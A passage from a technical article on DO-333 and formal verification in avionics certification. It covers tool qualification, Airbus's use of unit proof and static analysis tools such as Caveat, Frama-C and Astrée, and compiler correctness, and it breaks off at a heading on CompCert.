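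People who wanted the supplement to succeed raised the more specific doubts. Joyce asked what evidence an applicant could give a regulator that a method was sound, given that some tools were never meant to be sound. Joyce also doubted that current tools could find unintended functions in a program. Without a substitute for structural coverage, a team might have to do almost as much testing as before. Cofer wanted the requirements to be strict enough that only applicants with sufficient expertise would meet them.

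Cofer also warned about false hypotheses, which can mislead inexperienced users. Suppose the contract for `on_ground` mistakenly assumes that `speed` is both below 0 and above 70. No input satisfies this assumption, so any conclusion follows logically from it. A theorem prover will therefore accept a proof that the function always returns the right answer, even though the proof covers no real case.

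### What DO-333 demands of a formal method

The committee's main session approved the supplement in 2010, and RTCA published it as DO-333 in December 2011. The supplement leaves the development process almost unchanged. A team may write its requirements in a formal notation without following DO-333, which applies only if the team wants a formal analysis to count as verification. The team may also use formal methods for some objectives and ordinary methods for the rest.

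The change was modest for requirements, design and source code, because DO-178B already accepted reviews and analyses there. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a paper on the draft supplement by Brown, Delseny and other subgroup members, treats formal analysis as one more kind of analysis. It can do some of this work better than a reviewer or a tester. For example, a proof may verify a requirement containing "never", which no finite set of tests can generally do. Reviewers must still judge whether a derived requirement, such as reading the landing-gear switches every 20 milliseconds, ought to exist, because formal analysis cannot show that.

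Replacing tests with proofs was difficult for executable object code because DO-178B provided only for testing there. Under DO-333, formal analysis can replace some of that testing. Wherever the applicant uses formal analysis, the notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and meaning. The applicant must also justify the soundness of the method and describe and justify every assumption, including those about the target computer and the ranges of the data.

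Cofer shows what this evidence might look like for software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. Engineers at Rockwell Collins wrote the high-level requirements as English "shall" statements, translated them into a logic for statements about time, and used a model checker to compare the design with them. Cofer cites published definitions of the logic and the rules that translate the design diagrams into a formal model as evidence for the notation, and published literature on the search algorithms as evidence for soundness. Independent reviewers also compared each formula with the English sentence it came from.

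DO-333 requires a check of this kind because a correct proof about a mistranslated requirement doesn't show that the system meets the original requirement. The formal version must be a conservative representation of the original, meaning that anything true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a power supply with three inputs: *x* switches it on, *z* switches it off, and *y* can also switch it on. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out *y*. If the power in the model stays off after *z* until the next *x*, an analysis can prove something that is false of the real system. A conservative model would let the power come on at any time after *z*. It would support fewer conclusions, but all of them would hold for the real system.

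Joyce saw no clear way to show that a formula conservatively represents an English sentence, since the sentence has no exact meaning to compare the formula with. DO-333 relies on review for this, and warns that the review may be difficult if the gap between the sentence and the formula is wide.

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, so the applicant must also show that the compiler preserved whatever the proof established. DO-333 calls this property preservation. The usual approach, according to Moy and Ledinot, is to ban language features that make the machine code hard to trace, choose compiler options that preserve the program's structure, and use the compiler vendor's analysis of how source statements map to machine instructions.

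*Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) proposes another method for programs in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language whose contracts can be executed. The team runs its integration tests with the contracts switched on, so that the program checks them during execution. If the compiler had broken a proved property, a contract would very probably fail. The team then repeats the tests with the contracts switched off and confirms that the outputs are identical. This evidence is weaker than the proof it supports, because the tests cover only a sample of possible executions. Moy saw no reasonable way to show that a compiler always preserves the meaning of a program. For C, however, the CompCert compiler comes with a machine-checked proof of most of its translation.

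Moy, who manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, wrote that five years after the supplement's adoption, no one had acknowledged using it in a certification project, and attributed this to a lack of consensus about how to apply it. Rockwell Collins prepared NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* to supply worked examples.

### Four activities in place of structural coverage

Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the code. But coverage analysis can expose missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for, so a team that drops it needs another way to find them. DO-333 therefore replaces it with four activities.

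The first is to show complete coverage of each requirement. Tests only sample the possible inputs, whereas a sound proof covers every input its assumptions allow. The team must therefore justify the assumptions. If a proof about `on_ground` assumes that `speed` lies between 0 and 300, someone must show that the sensor and the software that reads it can never deliver a value outside that range. A tool that analyzes only this function cannot show this, because it depends on the hardware and on other parts of the program.

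The second activity is to show that the set of requirements is complete. Suppose the only requirement for `on_ground` were "if both legs are compressed, return true". A function that always returned true would satisfy it, so a proof would succeed even though the function could cause the spoilers to extend in flight. A requirements-based test would also pass. But if the programmer had written the full logic, coverage analysis, unlike a proof, would show that the decision never came out false, which should lead the team to the missing requirement.

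DO-333 therefore calls for the applicant to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. If the requirements come as a list of cases, a tool can check that they do not overlap and that together they cover every input. Another simple check confirms that each case mentions every output. Moy and Ledinot add a manual review, because completeness is judged against the intended function, which exists partly in the engineers' heads. Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a team that cannot show completeness must go back to structural coverage analysis.

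The third activity is to look for unintended data flow. Suppose a programmer left a debugging line in `on_ground` that clears a fault warning in the braking system. The tests check only the value the function returns, so they pass. The line runs in every test, so statement coverage is complete. A proof about the returned value would also succeed. To find the line, the team specifies which data the function may read and change, and a tool compares this specification with the code. SPARK and Frama-C both have notations for writing it. This is the easiest of the four activities to automate, but engineers must still specify the intended flows and, when the tool finds an extra one, decide whether a requirement is missing or the code is wrong.

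The last activity is to find extraneous code, which is code that corresponds to no requirement. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the term covers code that can run as well as "dead code", which is in the program by mistake and can never run. Testers find both kinds by looking for code their tests did not execute. Because no practical formal tool can find every instance, DO-333 calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)".

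The other three activities reduce what this review has to look for. If the requirements specify every output and the proof covers every input, code that can run has no effect on the results beyond what the requirements allow. Only unreachable code remains, and at Airbus an independent reviewer reads the source to find it. This review is also the committee's answer to Joyce's worry about unintended functions. It is the least rigorous part of the scheme, and Moy and Ledinot say that the details vary from project to project. But unreachable code that a reviewer misses does no harm unless a later change or a hardware fault causes it to run.

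Joyce reports the subgroup's conclusion that it was practical to establish coverage of a software component by formal methods or by tests, but not by a combination. Suppose a team proves nine of a component's ten low-level requirements and tests the tenth. Coverage analysis would flag most of the code because the nine proved requirements have no tests, and nobody could easily tell these harmless gaps from real ones. Under the rule as Joyce states it, the team would need conventional coverage and would have to test the nine proved requirements too, which makes partial proof much less attractive. The subgroup allowed for a combined measure if researchers could devise one.

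### The tests that stay

Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory" and will be the primary means of verifying the executable object code. Some properties of that code are exceptions. Airbus uses static analysis to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most stack memory it can use. These results are better than measurements because a tester can rarely be sure of having triggered the slowest path.

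Proof mainly replaces tests of single functions against low-level requirements. The integrated software is still tested on the target hardware. A proof of `on_ground` takes the values of `left`, `right` and `speed` as given, so it does not show whether the landing-gear switch sends a 1 when the leg is compressed or when it is extended, whether the program reads the right memory address, or whether a new reading arrives every 20 milliseconds. Engineers find these mistakes by loading the program into the real computer and operating the switches. Cofer thought that formal analysis might one day show that object code is compatible with its processor, but that would require a formal model of the processor and its connections, and the model could be wrong.

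EASA acknowledges that formal methods may improve the detection of runtime errors. For levels A and B, it still recommends that developers consider protection while the program runs, such as a check before each division, because static analysis alone may not be an adequate defence.

### Why a code generator faces stricter demands than a prover

A proof that replaces tests usually comes from a tool, and the tool may have bugs. Tool qualification provides the evidence a team needs before it can rely on a tool's output without checking it separately. DO-178C states when a tool needs qualification, and DO-330, RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), explains how to qualify it. DO-330 explains that it is a separate document partly because tool developers often have no background in the aviation guidance.

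DO-178C sorts tools by what an error in them could do. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error into the flight software. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could only fail to detect one. Criterion 3 applies if the team relies on the tool only for the check it performs, such as checking source code against the project's coding standard. Criterion 2 applies if the team also uses the tool's results to justify skipping some other check. A proof tool that compares source code with low-level requirements would meet criterion 3 if it replaced only a review of the source code, and criterion 2 if the team also used its results to drop tests of the object code.

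The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table follows EASA's guidance.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other checks | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
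| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 takes about as much effort as developing level A flight software. TQL-5 takes far less, and according to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, a team can achieve it without any data from the tool's maker. The team writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests that the tool does it in the team's own working environment, and examines the tool's known problems. TQL-4 adds a full description of the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool meets its requirements, which generally calls for the maker's help. A team that cannot get this evidence may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit for it.

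The rules are stricter for code generators than for verification tools because a bug in a code generator can, by itself, put a mistake into a correct program. A bug in a verification tool does harm only if a programmer has also made a mistake that the tool misses, and the remaining checks miss it too. Pothon describes verification as a series of filters. The committee also did not want to discourage teams from using verification tools.

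The argument is weaker when a proof replaces unit tests, because the team has removed one of the remaining checks. Criterion 2 exists for this reason, but it raises the tool qualification requirements only for software at levels A and B, and only to TQL-4. That seems defensible while integration tests and reviews remain, but it would be hard to defend if a prover were the last check on a class of errors.

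KCG, the code generator in SCADE Suite, is an example of a tool that gets the stricter treatment. Engineers use SCADE Suite, made by the software company Ansys, to draw control software as block diagrams and state machines. Ansys' *Methodology Handbook* treats the finished model as the low-level requirements and architecture. KCG then translates the model into C, and Ansys supplies evidence to support KCG's qualification at TQL-1. Each applicant must still qualify KCG for its use on a particular system.

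If KCG were unqualified, the team would have to review the generated C as though a person had written it. Pothon explains that with a qualified generator, the team can claim credit for most of the source code objectives, including compliance with the low-level requirements, traceability and conformance to the coding standard. The team must still confirm that the generator processed every part of the model, and analyse execution time and stack use after the code is generated.

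The team may also be able to reduce its low-level testing. It can run tests derived from the model or from the higher-level requirements behind the model, or it can rely on tests of code generated from a representative set of models, performed once when the tool was qualified. The last option saves the most testing because the team does not repeat those tests for every release, but the team must show that the sample represents its own models.

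Qualification establishes only that, in Pothon's words, "What is in the model is in the code". If an engineer drew the spoiler logic in SCADE and forgot the flooded runway, KCG would reproduce the mistake in the C code. That code must also be compiled, and a bug in the compiler could introduce an error into the flight software just as directly. A team that wanted to trust a compiler without checking its output would therefore have to qualify it under criterion 1. CompCert's proof has made that more realistic.

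DO-330 requires evidence that a tool does what its requirements say. For formal verification tools, DO-333 also requires evidence that the underlying method is sound. A thousand successful trials of a prover would not establish soundness, and *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* observes that most practising engineers do not understand the concept well. Such tools had rarely gone through qualification when NASA commissioned a study. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes that study, in which researchers led by the firm Kestrel Technology spent 2014 to 2016 examining soundness and simulating the qualification of two tools, the model checker Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation engine CodeHawk.

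A second NASA-funded project tried to avoid qualifying the complicated tool. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated having a model checker write out a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program, the proof checker, can check. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The applicant would then qualify the proof checker instead of the model checker. If a bug in the model checker produced a bad proof, a correct proof checker would reject the certificate. The applicant would still have to show that the formal model matched the real software and that the property matched its requirement, because the proof checker checks only the mathematics.

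## Case reports from Airbus: proof and static analysis in production

Airbus began moving formal tools into production ten years before DO-333 appeared. In a conference keynote, Airbus (2004) said that it would keep testing, but that testing alone would not meet its future needs. Its software was growing with each new aircraft, and verification was taking a rising share of development costs. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) put that share at about 70 percent by 2018.

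### The tools and the credit they earned

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) lists Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer as the first tools to reach Airbus's development teams, from 2001 on. Airbus qualified all three, so their results count towards certification. Since 2002, it has used Caveat for what it calls unit proof, which means proving each function against its low-level requirements instead of unit testing it.

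Airbus first used unit proof on one critical application on the A380. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes a deliberately low-key introduction that changed only the detailed design and the unit verification. Airbus later used unit proof on the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport. It wanted to verify the finished source or machine code rather than a model of it, so it did not adopt model checking, as Delmas and Souyris (2007) explain in *Astrée*.

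The table shows how Airbus was using each tool in 2018.

| Tool | What it establishes | What it analyses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat, then Frama-C/WP | A function meets its contract | C source, one function at a time | Credit, in place of unit tests |
| Fan-C | Data and control flow match the design | C source | Credit |
| aiT | Upper limit on execution time | Machine code | Credit |
| StackAnalyzer | Upper limit on stack memory | Machine code | Credit |
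| Astrée | No runtime errors | C source, whole program | In use before certification |
| Fluctuat | Limit on rounding error | C source | Moving to development teams |

### Unit proof on a small function

During detailed design, an engineer writes a function's low-level requirements as a contract in formal logic and lists the data the function may read and change. A programmer then writes the C code. A tool extracts the code's actual data flow, and the engineer compares it with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

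Suppose a function has to keep a value `x`, such as a rudder command, between two limits. (This example is invented.)

```c
int clamp(int x, int min, int max) {
    if (x < min) return min;
    if (x > max) return max;
    return x;
}
```

The postcondition is min ≤ result ≤ max. To check it, the tool works backwards from the postcondition, using a method from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At each `return`, it replaces "result" with the value the function returns there. At each `if`, it records what must be true for the program to take each branch. This gives one formula for each path through the function.

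| Path | Value returned | What the prover must show |
|---|---|---|
| x < min | min | min ≤ min ≤ max |
| x ≥ min and x > max | max | min ≤ max ≤ max |
| x ≥ min and x ≤ max | x | min ≤ x ≤ max |

The formula for an `x` within the limits follows from the conditions on its path. The formulas for an `x` outside the limits both reduce to min ≤ max, which the code doesn't guarantee, so the proof fails. It should fail, because when x = 4, min = 5 and max = 3, x is below the minimum and the function returns 5, which is above the maximum.

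If min is greater than max, every `x` is either below min or above max, so the function always returns a wrong answer. The postcondition therefore holds exactly when min ≤ max. Dijkstra called such a condition the weakest precondition, because it restricts the inputs no more than necessary. Once the engineer adds it to the contract, the prover can assume it and prove all three formulas. With 32-bit integers, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of the three inputs, and the proof covers every one that satisfies min ≤ max.

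The failed proof showed that a design decision was needed, but not which one. The engineer added a precondition, but could instead have decided what the function should return when the limits are the wrong way round and asked the programmer to handle that case.

The contract is still too weak, because a function that always returned `min` would satisfy it. A complete contract has three cases: return `min` if `x` is below `min`, `max` if `x` is above `max`, and `x` otherwise. Airbus combines the proof tool with a manual review to perform the completeness check that DO-333 requires.

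### Leftovers and assumptions

An engineer has to investigate every formula the prover fails to prove. The code may be wrong, the contract may be wrong, or the formula may be true but too hard for the prover. In the last case, the engineer can transform the formula step by step, with the tool checking each step, until it is plainly true. The tool saves the steps and replays them when the code changes.

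To prove a loop correct, someone usually has to supply an invariant. For a function that clamps every element of an array, the invariant could be "all elements before position *i* are within the limits". This is true at the start, when there are no earlier elements, and each pass through the loop keeps it true. When *i* reaches the end of the array, the invariant implies the postcondition. No tool can find a suitable invariant for every loop, but Airbus keeps a library of several hundred templates for common loops.

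In unit proof, when one function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with its contract. A programmer who misunderstands what the called function is for can therefore make a mistake that unit proof will not catch. In 2009 Airbus was developing "integration proof", which would treat several functions together, but Souyris and colleagues had not yet decided how to show that it covered the code. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language and checks them with integration tests.

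Somebody must also ensure that every caller of `clamp` respects min ≤ max. In 2018 reviewers still checked some preconditions by reading the code, although Airbus planned to use static analysis instead.

Caveat also assumed that the program had no runtime errors, and it handled aliasing poorly, where two pointers refer to the same piece of memory. If a function writes 1 through pointer `a` and then 2 through pointer `b`, a proof that `a` still points to 1 is wrong when both pointers hold the same address. Airbus limited aliasing through its coding rules and reviewed the rest by hand.

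For a new aircraft, Airbus often develops the flight-control computer and its software together, almost from scratch. Souyris and colleagues point out that running thousands of unit tests on the new computer also reveals hardware defects early, a benefit Airbus would lose by dropping the tests. They therefore expected to keep more tests than the software alone would need.

### Proving the absence of runtime errors with Astrée

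Unit proof needs separate evidence that the program has no runtime errors, because after some of these errors a C program can do anything. Delmas and Souyris give an example in which an array `t` has four elements, numbered 0 to 3, an index `i` lies between 0 and 10, and `x` equals 1:

```c
t[i] = 0;
y = 1/x;
```

Astrée warns about the first line but not the second. It treats any execution with `i` above 3 as having failed at the first line, so from then on it considers only values of `i` from 0 to 3. On a real computer, though, writing to `t[4]` might overwrite `x` with 0, and the next line would divide by zero. Because one real alarm can hide others, engineers must explain or eliminate every alarm before they can claim a proof.

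Astrée carries its range calculation through the whole program, and loops are the hardest part. Consider this one:

```c
n = 0;
while (n < 100) n = n + 1;
```

At the top of the loop, the tool calculates that `n` is 0, then between 0 and 1, then between 0 and 2. Following every pass would take too long in a program that loops for an entire flight, so the tool uses a shortcut called widening. If the upper limit keeps rising, the simplest form of widening raises it to the largest value the variable can hold, here 2,147,483,647. The range can't grow further, so the calculation stops. Inside the loop, the test `n < 100` cuts the range back to 0–99, so adding 1 is safe. After the loop, however, the tool can establish only that `n` is at least 100, when in fact it is exactly 100. If the next line adds 1 to `n`, the tool raises a false alarm about overflow.

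Astrée's developers at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris reduced such alarms by specialising the tool for programs that Airbus generates from control diagrams drawn in SCADE or its predecessor, SAO. These programs repeat a fixed cycle of reading inputs, calculating, writing outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) describes several kinds of approximation that the team added for these programs.

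A clock counter that goes up by one every cycle would eventually overflow if the program ran forever, but a flight has a maximum length. An Airbus configuration sets the limit at 3.6 million cycles, or ten hours at one cycle every 10 milliseconds, and the counter can't overflow in that time.

Generated code often sets a true-or-false variable, such as `ok = (d != 0)`, and much later divides by `d` if `ok` is true. A tool that keeps only a separate range for each variable doesn't record the connection between `ok` and `d`, so it warns about the division, but Astrée can track that connection.

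Analyzing digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, required its own mathematics. A filter might calculate each output as 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus the new input. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, the outputs stay within a modest constant multiple of that range. But if a tool tracks only that the earlier outputs lie between −*M* and *M*, it calculates that the next could be as large as 2.2*M* + 1, and this limit grows every cycle until the tool reports an overflow. Astrée instead tracks a relation between successive outputs, geometrically an ellipse, that gives a fixed limit.

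According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the A340's primary flight-control software had no runtime errors. It analyzed the 132,000 lines in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, without human help. The team began extending Astrée to the A380's software in January 2004.

### From 467 alarms to zero

Airbus engineers then tried Astrée themselves on a control program of about 200,000 lines, with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

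Delmas and Souyris traced many of these alarms to one short piece of code that the program used repeatedly. Astrée was widening too often there, so one use of the code made a variable's range 200 times larger, and the next use enlarged it further. The engineers had no setting to correct this, so they sent a small example to the ENS team, which added an option to widen less often. With that option, 327 alarms remained.

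Many of the others came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between neighbouring entries. Suppose the entries are 0, 10, 25 and 45. The differences are 10, 15 and 20, so the division is safe. But if Astrée records only that the lower entry is between 0 and 25 and the upper one between 10 and 45, it can't rule out that the two are equal. The engineers inserted an instruction that made Astrée analyse each position in the table separately. This eliminated those alarms and others that depended on them, leaving 11.

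At least one of the 11 was real. The program read two hardware registers, checked that both values were at least 25, and then divided by their sum. But it read the registers again to calculate the sum, and by then the hardware could have changed both values to zero. To trigger the error, a tester would have had to change them in the instant between the two readings. A reviewer could easily have missed it because the check appears to protect the division.

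The engineers eventually reduced the count to zero. They were not experts in static analysis, as Delmas and Souyris stress, but they depended on people who were. On another Airbus program, which reformats data and barely belongs to the family for which ENS designed Astrée, they again needed a change to the tool. Delmas and Souyris conclude that customer and supplier must work closely together, since any change to a program can bring back false alarms that only the supplier can remove.

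By 2015 Airbus was using Astrée on level A software programs of up to 650,000 lines. Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an industrial use of sound static analysis*, say that Airbus ran the analysis before certification and planned to qualify the tool and claim certification credit later. Until then, the analysis was done in addition to the required reviews and tests.

### Execution time, stack memory and rounding error

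aiT and StackAnalyzer answer narrower questions about the machine code. On Airbus's most critical computers, the designers fix the order and timing of all tasks in advance, so they need to know the longest time each task can take. aiT calculates an upper limit using a model of the processor and its memory. An imprecise analysis here produces an overestimate instead of a false alarm, which may waste processor time but is safe if the model is right. StackAnalyzer does the same for the stack, the memory where a task keeps its temporary data. If a task needs more than the designers reserved, it fails in flight.

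Fluctuat analyzes rounding errors. Computers store most fractions inexactly; 0.1, for example, has no exact binary form. Each rounding error is tiny, but control software performs thousands of rounded operations every cycle, and the errors can accumulate. For each result, Fluctuat calculates a range for the value and for its difference from the exact mathematical answer. It also shows which operations contribute most to the error. Engineers used to do this analysis by hand, which Souyris and colleagues call slow and prone to mistakes. Airbus has applied Fluctuat to libraries of basic operations and short chains of calculation, but not to complete programs.

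The tools also support one another. Proofs are much easier if the prover can assume that numbers never overflow, that pointers are valid and don't overlap, and that floating-point numbers behave like exact real numbers. Astrée checks the assumptions about overflow and pointers, and Fluctuat shows that the rounding errors are small enough to ignore. Because the proofs depend on these checks, a wrong input range given to Astrée could undermine unit proofs throughout the program.

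### Programs that do several things at once

Software for cockpit displays, warnings and maintenance is less critical than flight-control software but often more complicated. It runs as several threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor and can interrupt one another. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, so tests cover very few of them. The original Astrée was not sound for multithreaded programs.

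Miné and Delmas describe an extension called AstréeA. It first analyses each thread as if that thread ran alone, and records the values the thread writes to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, allowing for the values the others might have written, and repeats this until no new values appear. Suppose one thread sets `d` to 5 and divides by it, while another sometimes sets `d` to 0. The first round finds no error, but the second takes into account that `d` may be 0, so the tool warns about the division.

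The method assumes a single-core processor, which matched Airbus's practice at the time. It also requires a model of the operating system. For ARINC 653, a standard interface for avionics operating systems, the model was 3,900 lines long, and a mistake in it could make the result unsound.

| Program | Level | Lines | Alarms | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display application | C | 2.1 million | 1,095 | 24 hours |
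| Similar application for another aircraft | C | 1.9 million | 8,573 | 154 hours |
| Later version of that application | C | 2.2 million | 10,735 | 160 hours |
| Part of a maintenance application | E | 32,000 | 865 | 50 minutes |
| Part of a display platform | C | 33,000 | 932 | 35 hours |

Researchers analysed the first program, and people at Airbus, including an intern who had never used static analysis, analysed the others. This is good evidence that engineers can run the tool. The alarm counts are less encouraging. The French national research agency (ANR), which funded the work, gives the goal as zero false alarms in *INS*. By 2015, Miné and Delmas had settled for a target of one alarm per 500 lines of handwritten code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code, which they considered "almost but not quite reached".

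Their own figures are further off than that suggests. About one in 125 handwritten lines had an alarm in the cockpit display application, and one in 25 did in the later version of the similar application. For generated code, the rates were about one in 5,000 and one in 480. At only ten minutes each, the 10,735 alarms would take an engineer about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work.

### Replacing Caveat with Frama-C

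By 2010 Caveat was obsolete. Its maker, the French public research organisation CEA, had a newer platform, Frama-C, with a component called WP for weakest-precondition proofs. Correnson (2017) describes the replacement from CEA's side in *From 80% to 99% An Industrial Collaboration for Automating Frama-C/WP*.

Caveat already proved 96 percent of its formulas automatically, and Airbus wanted the new tool, WP, to beat this on a benchmark of 16 Airbus modules. In early trials in 2011, WP proved less than half of the formulas. For one function with many consecutive `if` statements, it ran out of time before producing the formulas. CEA then wrote a program called Qed to simplify each formula before passing it to the theorem prover, partly because many irrelevant assumptions slow provers down.

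In 2012 the success rates for individual modules ranged from 35 to 100 percent, with an average of 83. The average reached 96 percent in 2014 and 98 percent in 2016, or over 99 percent when engineers could guide the remaining proofs. (These averages give each listed module equal weight.)

The rise from 80 to 99 percent in the title therefore measures WP's improvement over its own earlier results. Airbus gained only two or three percentage points over Caveat, but WP also made the manual reviews of aliasing unnecessary, which mattered more for daily work. Three CEA researchers had improved WP by going through the benchmark's failures one by one, so the final score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new code.

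### The process of 2018 to 2020

Better proof tools had a limited effect on cost as long as the work around them stayed manual. Low-level requirements were still mostly informal pseudo-code. Testers worked out the expected results from it by hand, and other engineers then reviewed the tests. Where Airbus used proof, engineers had to write the contracts separately. Airbus therefore redesigned the process under the name New Ways of Working and set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent.

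Designers now describe the architecture and the low-level requirements in two formal languages that Airbus created. Software uses these descriptions to generate the outline of the C code, the documentation and most of what the verification tools need. It can translate a contract either into formulas for Frama-C or into a test program that checks the results automatically. The engineer only chooses the input values for the test.

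The choice between proof and test is made separately for each function and recorded in a configuration file. Each function is either completely proved or tested to the structural coverage required for its software level, which avoids the problem of mixed coverage that Joyce described.

Brahmi and colleagues demonstrate the process on a real function that reports whether a hardware data transfer has finished. Its contract covers three cases, "busy", "error" and "OK", and requires the function to read the hardware's status register exactly once, which would rule out the double reading behind the division-by-zero alarm. Frama-C proved without human help that the function meets its contract. For the whole module, engineers wrote 22 percent of the design, code and verification data, and software generated the rest.

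In 2018, two medium-sized projects were using the process. Proof could verify about 90 percent of the code, and about 90 percent of the proofs were automatic once engineers supplied the loop invariants. This was below both the benchmark results and Airbus's target of 95 percent.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives better figures after two years of use. About 60 developers were building three new products with 3,315 C functions between them, and unit proof covered 98.5 percent of those functions. Engineers had to write loop invariants for 336 functions and finish some proofs by hand for 75. The products also contained 230 assembly routines, which Airbus can only test. Proof covered about 92 percent of all routines when these are included.

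By then the certification authority had accepted the project plans, and Airbus had made the process mandatory for new avionics software developed in-house. Each developer took a 12-day course first. Airbus had also switched to static analysis for checking preconditions, so Astrée could verify that callers of a function like `clamp` respect min ≤ max.

The same presentation lists several problems. Some developers split the software into too many small functions. This can make each proof easier, but it leaves more calls between functions, where unit proof is weakest. Others wrote the code before the contract, which makes the proof much less useful because a contract derived from the code can repeat its mistakes. Some designs also needed more rework than expected because developers found it hard to turn informal requirements into formal ones.

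Brahmi and colleagues promised a full account once the first products were complete, but Airbus does not appear to have published comparable figures since. In 2018 they named the Multi-Function Computer for ATR's regional turboprops as one of the next projects. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that CompCert, the verified compiler in Airbus's process, has been qualified for that computer.

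### What the process saves

Airbus has published no accounts of what formal verification costs or saves. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review that favours formal verification, confirms this and gives a typical saving of 30 to 50 percent, taken from industry surveys rather than from Airbus. Moy and Ledinot, who wrote with an Airbus engineer, say without giving a figure that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing even after the extra work on compiled code, mainly because it makes maintenance easier.

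The closest thing to an Airbus figure is a 2018 forecast by Brahmi and colleagues, who were "very confident" of a 50 percent productivity gain. They had "no definite productivity measures" and had not met the 75 percent target. The forecast covers only design and unit verification. If those phases made up 40 percent of a project's cost, halving that cost would save 20 percent of the total.

Not all of that saving would come from proof, either. Airbus introduced formal contracts, generated code, automatic test programs and a new build system at the same time. Brahmi and colleagues say that unit testing also became far more automatic. A company that adopted everything except the theorem prover might get much of the benefit, but nobody has tried this for comparison.

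There is even less evidence about safety. Airbus has not developed the same software twice, once with unit tests and once with unit proof, and these reports do not give the number of errors that either method found and the other would have missed. The division-by-zero alarm shows that Astrée can find a subtle error in real avionics code, but one example is not enough to estimate how often it does so. Almost all the writers worked for Airbus or helped to make the tools, and companies have little reason to publish failed trials.

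The reports are much stronger evidence that the methods are practical. A few well-documented projects are enough to show that proof can work on real flight software, and Airbus has described several over almost two decades. When Caveat became obsolete, Airbus could have gone back to unit testing, but it spent years helping to develop a replacement and then made the new process compulsory. It probably would not have done this if its engineers had found proof more expensive than testing.

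Other manufacturers may not get the same results. Airbus generates much of its control software from diagrams, its coding rules forbid many of the features that make analysis difficult, and it had direct help from the researchers who built Caveat, Frama-C and Astrée. A company with older, handwritten code and no such help would probably start with more false alarms and fewer automatic proofs.

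## Carrying a proof from source code to machine code

Unit proof covers C code, so its results hold on the aircraft only if the compiler translates that code correctly, and compilers have bugs. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mistranslated this function:

```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled version returned 1. A proof that the C function returns 0 would have been correct, but the program would still have given the wrong answer.

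In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical software, silently produced wrong code at some point. Switching off optimisation did not fully solve the problem, as Csmith still exposed two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM, both free compilers.

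### Compiling without optimisation

Aircraft makers have traditionally dealt with this risk by keeping the compiler's output simple and testing it. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, describes how Airbus did this in 2011. Engineers drew the control laws in SCADE from a library of "symbols", such as additions, filters and delays, and a qualified generator turned each symbol into C. The compiler was a commercial product, and Airbus could not realistically qualify it without knowing its inner workings.

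Airbus instead switched off the optimisations, so that the compiler translated each symbol into one of a few predictable patterns of machine instructions. Testers covered each pattern to the MC/DC standard. After every compilation, an automatic check confirmed that each symbol in the program matched a tested pattern. Tests of the integrated software on the real computer gave further evidence about the compiler, the assembler (which turns the compiler's text output into binary) and the linker. This approach suited a team that sometimes had to code and verify a million-line program in a few days and could not retest all of it each time.

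Compiling without optimisation made the code slower. An unoptimised symbol that adds two numbers takes four instructions: load the first number from memory, load the second, add them, and store the result. The next symbol then loads that result back from memory. An optimising compiler can keep all three values in registers, the processor's small set of storage slots, so that only the addition remains. Engineers have to show that every task meets its deadline in the worst case, so slow code limits how much work they can give the computer.

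### What CompCert's theorem guarantees

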